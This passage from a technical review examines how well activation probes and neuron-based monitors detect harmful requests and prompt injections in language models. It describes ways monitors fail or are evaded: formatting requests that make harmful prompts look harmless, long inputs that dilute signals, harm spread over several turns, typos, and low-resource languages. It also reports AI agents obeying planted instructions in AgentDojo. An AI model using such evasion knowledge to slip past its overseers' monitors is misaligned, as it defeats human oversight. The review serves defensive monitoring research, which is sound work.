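Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a more extreme case in a model that operates websites from screenshots. They added banners with malicious instructions to some of the screenshots, and a probe on the model's activations separated these from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner text with gibberish of the same length, font and colour, the probe scored it just as high. Its AUROC for telling malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

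The probe did somewhat better at distinguishing malicious banners from harmless instructions, with an AUROC of 0.718, so it may respond partly to meaning. The evidence is limited because the test had only 20 malicious banners and the harmless instructions came from five templates.

A common sanity check would not have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues retrained the probe with randomly shuffled labels, and its AUROC on the real test labels fell to 0.492, close to chance. This is good evidence that the original score didn't come from memorizing noise. But the presence of a banner did distinguish the two classes, so a probe that had learned only to spot banners would also pass the check.

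When Li and colleagues hid the instructions in a page's text instead, the probe's AUROC was only 0.705 or 0.771, depending on where the text was. A classifier given just four numbers, including how much longer each prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000. It would be useless in practice, where there is no clean version to compare against, but its score shows that a classifier could pass this test without detecting anything malicious.

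A shortcut can also go undetected in tests on several datasets if they all contain it. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes bioweapons classifiers trained on synthetic prompts. One learned feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to requests for academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headings. Removing it and retraining made the classifier worse on several synthetic test sets, where the shortcut had helped, but made no difference on prompts written by people.

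Bricken and colleagues added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each. The classifier built on learned features rated almost all 900 as harmless, and so did a classifier built on raw activations. Both had learned to treat formatting requests as a sign of harmlessness, but the learned features made this shortcut much easier to find. Readable neurons might help in the same way, although Bricken and colleagues considered them less specific than features.

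### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a probe's results depend on being trained and tested on the same datasets. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions planted in emails or web content, and harmless text. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

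Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. On Mosscap, which consists of attempts to extract a password, it fell from 99.5% on an ordinary test split to 79.4% when the probe was trained without that dataset. On harmless emails from the company Enron, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the probe flagged about one in six. On SafeGuard, a mixed set, accuracy hardly changed. Results for one model also don't predict results for another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, while a probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

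Part of the drop in AUROC may come from how the overall figure is calculated. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the overall AUROC compares scores across probes, even though a score of 0.6 from one probe may correspond to 0.3 from another. This can't explain the whole drop, because AUROCs within single datasets also varied widely, from 0.655 to 0.994.

The probes may have learned to recognize the datasets, which could explain the gap. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing a prompt's source would often reveal its label. Fomin found that a classifier on learned features could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But there is also evidence against this as the main cause. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight in the classifier by more than half, and found 14 shortcuts among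 the 50 features with the largest weights. Removing them changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Other features apparently made up for the loss, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for improving generalization also failed to close it.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using one harmful dataset and one harmless one. These probes caught between 15% and 42% of the prompts in AdvBench, depending on the harmful dataset. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 other sources, caught 90.8%. This suggests that variety in the training data helps a lot, although the probes also differed in other ways. Some of the improvement probably came from HarmBench, which is similar to AdvBench and was still in the training data. When Fomin left out both, combined accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A developer should therefore leave out groups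 of similar datasets as well as single ones.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, ran a similar test on 13 datasets and three newer or similar-sized models. They ranked the malicious prompts from every left-out dataset against the same pool of harmless ones, which makes the results easier to compare. Like Tillman and Mossing, they also added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to classify it. On Llama-3.1-8B this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points, and asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign". Naming the real classes helped only at strict thresholds, such as a 1% false-positive rate. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

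None of these tests used neurons. A builder who selects neurons with labelled examples could repeat the selection with each dataset left out and keep only the neurons selected every time. Choosing neurons by meaning requires no training data, but the builder should still set the threshold without using the test dataset. Fomin found that the best threshold for a probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so even a signal that ranks requests well can fail if its threshold was set on a different dataset.

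### Intended and actual alarm rates

Gao tested how closely actual false-positive rates match the rates an operator intends. For each monitor, Gao chose a threshold from its scores on harmless cases not used in training. If later cases come from the same distribution, this method keeps the false-positive rate below a limit with 95% confidence. Gao then ran the monitor on the test data without changing the threshold.

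One monitor was tested on detecting high-stakes requests, and another on predicting refusals. The hardest test used AgentDojo, in which an AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task and one tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. The monitor used the agent's activations just after the planted instruction to predict whether the agent would follow it. The agent tried each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely. The table gives the results for probes that used only activations.

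| What the probe predicts | AUROC | 5% limit: false positives / detection | 10% limit: false positives / detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.94 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Agent follows attacker (last token) | 0.80 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Agent follows attacker (average over tokens) | 0.92 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |

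In AgentDojo, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, although its threshold was set to limit them to 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Both sets came from the same benchmark and differed only in the users' tasks, so even a modest change in inputs can invalidate a threshold.

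At the 5% limit, the probe that averaged over tokens caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker at least once, despite an AUROC of 0.92. One reason is that the AUROC treats each attempt separately, while the detection rate is per case. But the two numbers can differ this much even without this mismatch. For example, if five of 100 harmless cases score above all 38 harmful ones and the other 95 score below them, the AUROC is 0.95, yet any threshold that allows fewer than five false alarms catches no harmful cases. With only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

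Thresholds can also be too cautious. The high-stakes monitor was allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless requests but flagged only 1%, and it missed half of the high-stakes ones. Gao set the threshold using only 69 harmless requests, and such a small sample requires a wide safety margin.

The number of harmless examples, m, needed to guarantee a false-positive rate below α with 95% confidence is at least

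m = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

For α = 5%, this gives 59 harmless examples. If the builder sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, the chance that more than 5% of harmless cases will exceed it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A 1% limit requires 299 examples, and the 0.009% limit from the base-rate example requires about 33,000. These are the minimums for setting any threshold at all, and meeting them doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch much. In a fourth test, on an agent that uses a web browser, Gao had only 23 suitable cases. This was too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao reported no detection rate, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

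The examples also have to be independent. Ten attempts at the same task, or ten rewordings of the same question, provide much less evidence than ten separate requests. Independence also affects how often a monitor raises false alarms in use. If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate per check and checks an agent ten times during a task, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks when the checks are independent, but in only 5% when they always agree. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms per task or per conversation, whichever unit an alarm interrupts.

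Choosing between monitors by AUROC can also favor the one that performs worse at a given false-positive limit. In one exploratory experiment, Gao trained a refusal probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with false positives limited to 10%, it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. At a 5% limit, the same approach reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

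### Errors in the labels

All these rates are accurate only if the labels are right. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 test requests labelled harmless are in fact harmful. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90% would flag about 10 of the harmless requests and 45 of the harmful ones. Its measured false-positive rate would be 0.55%, more than five times the true rate. Somebody should therefore read the highest-scoring requests labelled harmless before rejecting a monitor for its false-positive rate.

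Labeling errors can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. If a language model writes the labels and doesn't recognize attacks phrased as riddles, it will label them harmless, and a monitor that also misses them will be scored as correct. Having people label a random sample would reveal some of these errors.

Many datasets also give everything they contain the same label. Fomin's benchmark labels all of Mosscap as malicious, so if a participant typed an ordinary question and a probe let it through, the benchmark would count that as an error. It would score a probe as correct for flagging the question, even if the probe had just learned to recognize Mosscap's fixed system prompt.

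Labels can be accurate but describe something other than what the operator cares about. Li and colleagues labelled screenshots by whether they contained a planted instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it. Gao's AgentDojo labels record whether the agent carried out the attack. In 31 of Gao's 82 test cases, the agent followed the attacker in some attempts and not in others, so the two kinds of label often differ. An operator needs Li's kind to block planted instructions and Gao's kind to stop agents from obeying them.

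### Does the model have to use the signal?

A causal check tests whether the model uses what a monitor reads. A researcher can silence a neuron by setting its activation to zero, or to its average value, and then look for a change in the model's behaviour. A researcher can also silence a direction v, a vector of length 1, by replacing the residual stream r with r − (v·r)v, which removes the component of r along v. Chen and colleagues used another causal check, patching, on their safety neurons.

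Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons this way would take too long, so Arora and colleagues use gradients to estimate each neuron's influence on an output. A builder could do the same and then silence only the neurons with the largest estimated influence.

If silencing a neuron changes the behaviour, the model was using it. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because other neurons may do the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so it makes sense to silence related neurons together. Steering, which pushes an activation up or down, tests whether a neuron can change behaviour. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but a strong push can change behaviour through a neuron that the model normally hardly uses.

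In 2026, an independent researcher argued that developers shouldn't rely on a probe until they have removed its direction from the model and seen the behaviour change. The researcher tested refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using directions in the residual stream rather than neurons. They found directions for each behaviour both by logistic regression and by subtracting the average activations without the behaviour from those with it. By the researcher's account, all the directions could detect and steer the behaviour, but removing them often failed to reduce it. In Gemma-2, removing the difference of averages raised the refusal rate by 3 points, while removing the logistic regression's direction lowered it. For sycophancy in Llama-3, only removing the difference of averages worked.

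The suggested explanation is that a direction can detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as formal wording or sentence length. This is plausible, but the experiment is small. The results table also lists an AUROC of 0.49 for one direction in Mistral-7B, which doesn't fit the claim that every direction detected the behaviour well. Later layers might also restore what the researcher removed, making a direction look unused when the model does use it.

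The experiment supports the check for developers who want to change a model's behaviour with a probe's direction, but the case is weaker for a monitor that only raises alarms. A neuron can detect requests for malware even if the model would answer them just as well without that neuron. A monitor built on such a neuron fails when its signal no longer correlates with harmful requests, as happened when Bricken and colleagues added formatting requests to harmful prompts.

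A monitor should be harder to evade if it is built from neurons that the model needs for the harmful task itself. If a model can't write working malware with certain neurons silenced, a prompt that doesn't activate them will probably produce worse malware. This is the best argument for causal checks on monitors, but it depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. A neuron that causes refusals would pass a causal check for refusal, but a monitor built from it would probably still miss successful jailbreaks.

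A monitor that passes a causal check can still raise false alarms. The neurons that a model needs to write malware are probably also active when it explains malware to a student. A developer with limited time should therefore first measure error rates on hard negatives and on datasets left out of training, then use causal checks to choose between signals with similar error rates.

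## What happens when the inputs change?

A monitor that did well in testing may fail when users paste in a whole codebase, spread a request over several messages, make typing mistakes or write in Swahili. Some of these failures come from how the monitor pools its token scores, and these affect neuron classifiers as much as probes, because the pooling arithmetic is the same for both. Others come from the activations themselves, and for these the evidence about neurons is only indirect, because the main experiments all used probes on residual-stream vectors. Inputs deliberately designed to evade a monitor remain harder to handle than these natural changes.

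### Very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then tested them on very long inputs. To make a long attack, they added the code of several software projects to a short request for help with a cyberattack, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last project. They built harmless long inputs similarly from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

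The table gives error rates for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it classified the text directly. The researchers set the probes' thresholds without using any long inputs.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, peak moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
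| Sum of 20 maximums (MultiMax) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging over all tokens dilutes the harmful part of a long input. A 90-token request makes up one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token input, so if each of its tokens scores 10 points above the rest, the mean rises by only 0.001. Lowering the threshold hardly helps with long attacks. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks more weight in setting thresholds, the mean-pooled probe missed 13.7% of short attacks, down from 29.9%, but it still missed 99.1% of long ones, down from 100%.

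Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but false alarms build up with length. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one over 900,000 independent tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

To bring this down to 1%, the chance of a false alarm on each token would have to be about one in 90 million. Real tokens aren't independent, and high scores tend to cluster, which should make false alarms rarer overall but concentrate them in certain documents, such as the source code of a security tool.

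The MultiMax probe in the table caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, so it would be useless on long inputs. A similar probe with fewer maximums flagged only 7.8% of the harmless ones. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because results for this design varied a lot between training runs that differed only in random seed.

A rolling window works better because a 90-token request fills several ten-token windows, however long the rest of the input is. A false alarm usually requires several high scores close together. If each token has the same one-in-a-million chance of a high score, the chance that any two high-scoring tokens fall within the same ten-token window is only about one in 120,000. High scores tend to cluster, so the real rate is much higher, but the selected probe still flagged only 1.2% of harmless long inputs, compared with 0.7% of ordinary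 short ones.

Another remedy is to train on long inputs. This cut the attention-weighted probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, so attention weights can learn to pick out a short request from a long document. But it made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe, trained without any long inputs, had nearly the same weighted error over all the tests (2.64% compared with 2.38%).

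All of this applies to neurons too, because it depends on how the monitor pools scores. Taking each neuron's highest activation on a prompt, as Behrouzi and colleagues do, protects against dilution. But a threshold that suits 50-token prompts will probably be too low for 900,000-token documents, where even an irrelevant neuron has many more chances to reach a high value. A builder could average each neuron's activations over short windows before taking the maximum. It would also make sense to check false-positive rates separately for short, medium and very long inputs, because a single overall rate mostly reflects the most common length.

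A small text classifier used in place of the probe can also miss many attacks, especially long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model than Flash, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones.

### Conversations over several turns

Kramár and colleagues also tested probes on synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and gradually become malicious. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. It also flagged 11.5% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. The 11.5% figure is imprecise because all the published rates for the harmless conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. Seven false alarms out of 61 would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 22%.

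Among the other monitors, the linear probe with a moving average missed 5.4% of the malicious conversations but flagged 75% of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% and flagged 19.7%. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 63%.

Harm in a conversation may not be visible in any one message. If a user describes a company's network in the first message and writes "now do the same for the backup server" in the fifth, the fifth looks harmless on its own. This is probably a bigger problem than length, because training on long inputs only reduced the attention-weighted probe's misses on conversations from 35.9% to 29.3%.

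Pooling has limits for neurons as well as probes. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a neuron works on one token's vector at a time and can't compare tokens. It can respond to something in an earlier message only if the model's attention has already copied that information into the current token's residual stream. A neuron or a probe could then detect the harm on the last message. Otherwise, the monitor has to combine evidence from several messages itself.

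The obvious remedy for a probe would be more training data. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were malicious conversations, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't fully solve the problem. A monitor could also add up scores over a conversation, so that several mildly suspicious messages together raise an alarm. But a long, legitimate conversation between security engineers would also get a high score, so the operator would need harmless conversations of the same length to set the threshold.

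### New topics and sources

A company that wants to monitor a new service often has no real examples to train on. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested whether synthetic examples are a good enough substitute. Their probes are meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences for someone. This is broader than a harm category because it includes ordinary requests for medical or investment advice.

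GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples covering subjects such as healthcare, finance and education. The researchers removed many that a simple word-counting classifier could easily classify, so that the probe couldn't rely on words like "trivial". They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six datasets from other sources. Five contained real text, such as medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and attempts in several languages to get harmful answers. The sixth, about using software tools, was synthetic.

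The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, about as good as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes interactions, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be suitable for decisions that directly affect users.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned its particular criteria for high stakes. People agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another only 77.6% of the time, which makes this less of a concern.

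The most effective remedy was to add a few labelled examples from the new source. McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 such examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it exceeded 0.97, which was better than Llama-3.3-70B when prompted directly. Probes trained on both the synthetic data and the new examples did better than probes trained on the new examples alone.

Collecting those examples may be harder in practice because half of them were high-stakes. If only one request in a thousand is high-stakes, an operator would have to read about 16,000 random requests to find 16 high-stakes ones. Reading only the requests that the monitor flags would be quicker, but the operator would never see the kinds of request that the monitor misses.

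Labelled examples from the new source would help a weighted group of neurons much as they help a probe, because the operator can use them to adjust the weights. With a single neuron, the operator can only move the threshold or choose a different neuron. That is a disadvantage if the neuron responds to the wrong things in the new source, but a single neuron also can't overfit 32 examples as badly as a probe with thousands of weights.

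McKenzie and colleagues' results on pooling seem to contradict those from Gemini. Averaging did best, with or without attention weights, while taking the maximum or the best 40-token window usually did worse. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the stakes often depending on the whole conversation rather than on a few words. The maximum did nearly as well as averaging on doctor-patient conversations, where particular words may have been enough to indicate the stakes.

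Both results make sense if the pooling rule has to match the category. A request for malware can be one sentence in a million tokens, so a monitor should look for a peak. Signs that a user is becoming more distressed may be spread over many messages, none of them alarming alone, so an average may work better. Someone building a classifier from neurons also has to choose a pooling rule, and can test several on the same recorded activations.

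The researchers also wrote difficult prompts by hand. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when they removed the word "emergency". A neuron for emergencies would presumably make the same mistake. Jokes sometimes lowered the probe's scores for serious requests, and so did ethical-sounding language, as in a request that promoted "responsible money laundering".

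Passing uncertain cases to a language model helped here too. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the probe's score with the language model's, and treated the cases closest to the median probe score as uncertain. This was reasonable in their tests because half the examples were high-stakes. Most real requests are harmless, so nearly all of those near the median would be too. An operator should instead select cases with scores close to the alarm threshold.

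### Typing mistakes

Language models can usually understand a message with a few typing mistakes, but probes may be less reliable. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and measured how far this turned the residual-stream vector at the affected token. The average was between 43° and 56° in three open models. For comparison, the vectors of two different prompts were about 35° apart, on average, at the token that ends the user's message.

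Ten tokens after the mistake, the change in the vector's angle was below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads only the end of a message is therefore vulnerable mainly to mistakes near the end. A typo ten tokens before the end turned the vector at the end by about 5°, while replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26°.

David and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. They then made three or four small changes to each test message, mostly near the end, such as a wrong letter, a wrong capital or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-positive rate, a linear probe on the last token caught 97.4% of the original malicious prompts and 85.4% of the changed ones. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The researchers say resetting the threshold can't recover the lost detections.

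They also tried a much harsher test, with a typo in every second word. The table shows how far the detection rate fell for several probes, in percentage points, at the same false-positive rate.

| What the probe reads | A few mistakes near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean over all tokens, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
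| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximums over all tokens (MultiMax) | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Pooling over several tokens almost removes the problem when the mistakes are near the end. A more complex classifier does not solve it, since a small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe. When mistakes occur throughout the text, a plain average includes all the disturbed tokens, while attention weighting or taking the maximum can favour tokens that still give a clear signal.

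The second test, with typos in every second word, is less realistic, and part of its effect may come from the model misunderstanding the text. A language model judged answers to the original and altered messages equivalent in 82% to 96% of cases after the small changes, depending on the model tested and the type of prompt, but in only 50% to 76% after the typos. The small changes aren't based on measured user behaviour either, though each is a mistake people commonly make.

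These findings about which tokens to read should also apply to neurons. *Tripwire* selects neurons by their activations on the last token of a prompt, so a monitor that read them there would probably be sensitive to a wrong final punctuation mark. A monitor that uses each neuron's maximum activation over the prompt doesn't depend only on the last token.

David and colleagues didn't test how much a typo changes an individual neuron's activation. If the vector x pointed exactly along a neuron's gate weights g, turning it by 50° would reduce g·x by about 36%. Real vectors are rarely aligned that well, so the same turn could close the gate or leave g·x nearly unchanged. A neuron for ransomware might be inactive on "ransomwate" but activate a few tokens later, once the model has identified the intended word. A builder could check this by adding typos to the passages that activate the neuron most.

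Builders who have to keep a last-token probe can train it on messages with random mistakes. This raised its detection rate on altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8% without making it worse on clean ones.

A better remedy was to add about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message and read the probe at the end of that text, where the disturbance has mostly faded. The system then discards the stored computations for the added text, so the model answers the original message as usual. With the added text, a retrained probe caught 99.3% of malicious prompts that had no typing mistakes and 98.7% of those that did. Processing took less than 4 milliseconds longer when the model handled one request at a time.

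### What the added text should say

A fixed suffix can also help detect malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources. David and colleagues left each dataset out of training in turn and examined the results on the seven that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the last-token probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts without a suffix and 47.2% with one. Both figures are far below the 97% or more it caught on familiar sources.

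The wording of the suffix matters. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin compared instructions that differed in one respect at a time to find out why asking the model to classify a message helps with unfamiliar attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a fact about the ocean or telling the model to read carefully had almost no effect on the average AUROC. Asking it to classify the message by length lowered the average by 1.6 points, so not every classification task helps. However, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" had worked almost as well as the real ones.

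The table gives average detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, over nine datasets that the probe had not trained on:

| Model | No suffix | Suffix asking "malicious or benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 42% |

With the "A or B" suffix, Llama's average fell by 8 points compared with no suffix, although its AUROC improved. The effects also varied widely between datasets. On Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password, the "malicious or benign" suffix raised detection from 4.9% to 31.6% for Llama but lowered it from 14.9% to 0.5% for Qwen. The instruction to read carefully improved Llama's AUROC by about 8 points on each of two other datasets but reduced it from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap. An operator should test the exact wording on each kind of input that matters, then keep it fixed.

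David and Fomin have a partial explanation for Gemma. For each source of attacks, they computed a direction from harmless to malicious prompts. The average cosine between these directions was 0.18 without a suffix, which is nearly perpendicular, and 0.90 with a classification suffix. A direction learned from some sources therefore worked much better on another when the suffix was added. This doesn't explain the results for Llama, because its directions transferred well even without a suffix, yet adding one improved its AUROC slightly more than Gemma's.

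Adding a suffix helped probes that pooled over all tokens as well as probes that read one token. With pooling, 110 of 120 combinations of probe, model layer and suffix did better than the same probe without a suffix. This suggests that the suffix changes the activations in a useful way, so classifiers built from neurons might benefit too. But the result is specific to probes as well as to the pooling rule, so someone would have to test it with neurons.

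The suffix can cause a problem for neurons in particular. It contains the word "malicious", so a neuron that responds to that word would be active on every request. If the monitor took each neuron's maximum activation over all tokens, including the suffix, that neuron would no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The builder could leave the suffix out of the maximum, but that would also give up the suffix's benefit. The alternative is to read only the final token. The neurons that distinguish harmful requests at that token may be different from those that respond to harmful text, so the builder would have to select neurons again with the suffix in place.

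All these tests used single chat messages. David and Fomin say it is a conjecture that the benefit extends to conversations, tables, code or the output of software tools.

### Other languages

Language models are less safe in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six languages that are rare on the web, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. A monitor is therefore especially valuable in the rarer languages.

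Aziz and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to detect that the requests were harmful or detected it and answered anyway. They calculated a direction in the residual stream by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, using only the ten widely used languages. This direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rare languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful prompts scored lower in those languages, so a threshold set on English prompts would miss many of them.

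As a remedy, the researchers propose keeping the direction and resetting the threshold for each language. One or two harmful and harmless examples in a language were often enough to improve the classification. Calculating a new direction from so few examples usually worked less well. A single neuron's threshold could be reset the same way, although the researchers didn't test neurons.

Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that these results look good because the harmless prompts were too easy. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In one test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. In the other, the harmful and harmless prompts both came from XSTest, so the harmless ones were hard negatives. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B in some of the languages.

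| Language | Ordinary instructions | Similar-looking safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe seems to work in every language on ordinary instructions, but on similar-looking prompts in Amharic it is barely better than guessing. Results for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, were much the same.

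Translation errors don't seem to fully explain why the probe's AUROC drops more in some languages than in others. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, but AUROC dropped by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. They used the same translation model in both directions, so the check could miss some of that model's mistakes.

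The way models divide text into tokens may also matter. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. The number of tokens a language needs correlates with the drop in AUROC, but the classifier does much better in Hindi than in Amharic, even though the two need about the same number. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training data.

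The good results are harder to interpret because the probe trained on all the English prompts and was tested on translations of those same prompts. With 450 examples and 3,584 weights, it could have memorized which prompts were harmful. A high score in French may then partly reflect how similarly the model represents a French sentence and its English original, rather than the probe's ability to recognize a new harmful request in French. The paper also describes its 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests at one point, though 200 is the number of unsafe prompts in XSTest.

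The criticism that the harmless test prompts are too easy is still sound, because a new threshold works only if harmful and harmless prompts score differently. Suppose harmful requests score about 8 in English and 5 in Swahili, while ordinary harmless ones score about 2 in both. Lowering the Swahili threshold from 6 to 3.5 would catch the harmful requests without flagging the ordinary harmless ones. But if harmless questions about killing a computer process also score 5 in Swahili, no threshold will separate them from the harmful requests. The operator then needs a different signal or a second classifier that works in Swahili.

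*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also supports a more pessimistic view than Aziz and colleagues take. It found that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the patterns that English safety training produces, including when the prompts were adapted to the local culture. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that this weak connection causes the safety failures. But it suggests that testing on literal translations isn't enough, since people may express a threat or a plan for self-harm in ways that no English prompt would.

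None of these studies shows whether individual neurons transfer between languages better than probes do. A neuron that responds to the idea of a stolen password could work in Swahili without any new examples, while one that responds to the English word would not. A builder can test this by having a fluent speaker write harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones, then comparing the neuron's activations on them. If a request takes several times as many tokens in Telugu as in English, a ten-token pooling window covers much less of its meaning, so the builder may need a longer one.

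## What happens when the monitored model changes?

A monitor can stop working when the developer changes the model, even if users keep sending the same kinds of request. Storing the model's weights with fewer bits usually does little harm to a frozen monitor. Further training often does much more, and it can multiply the false-positive rate while AUROC stays almost the same. Most of the measurements come from probes that read the residual stream. The few studies of neurons suggest that training mostly preserves what a neuron responds to, but not how strongly it responds, which a threshold depends on.

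### Common kinds of update

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, 16 if the developer uses 4 bits. Suppose a neuron's 4,096 gate weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08, and the 16 values are evenly spaced over that range. Rounding then changes a typical weight by about 0.003. Most of these errors cancel out in g·x, so if the entries of x are about 1 in size, g·x changes by about 0.2. With 8 bits, it would change by only about 0.01.

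LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. The developer leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

W′ = W + BA

In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate weights of one layer's neurons form a 14,336 × 4,096 matrix W, which has nearly 59 million entries. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, has about 295,000 entries, or 0.5% as many. It can still change every neuron in the layer, because each row of BA alters one neuron's gate weights. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it, which means permanently adding BA to W.

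QLoRA combines the two methods. The developer quantizes W, usually to 4 bits, and trains a LoRA adapter on top.

A new version of a model, such as Llama 3.1 after Llama 3, can change every weight. It may also change the tokenizer, the maximum input length or the hidden text that the chat software puts around each message.

### Fine-tuning does more damage than quantization

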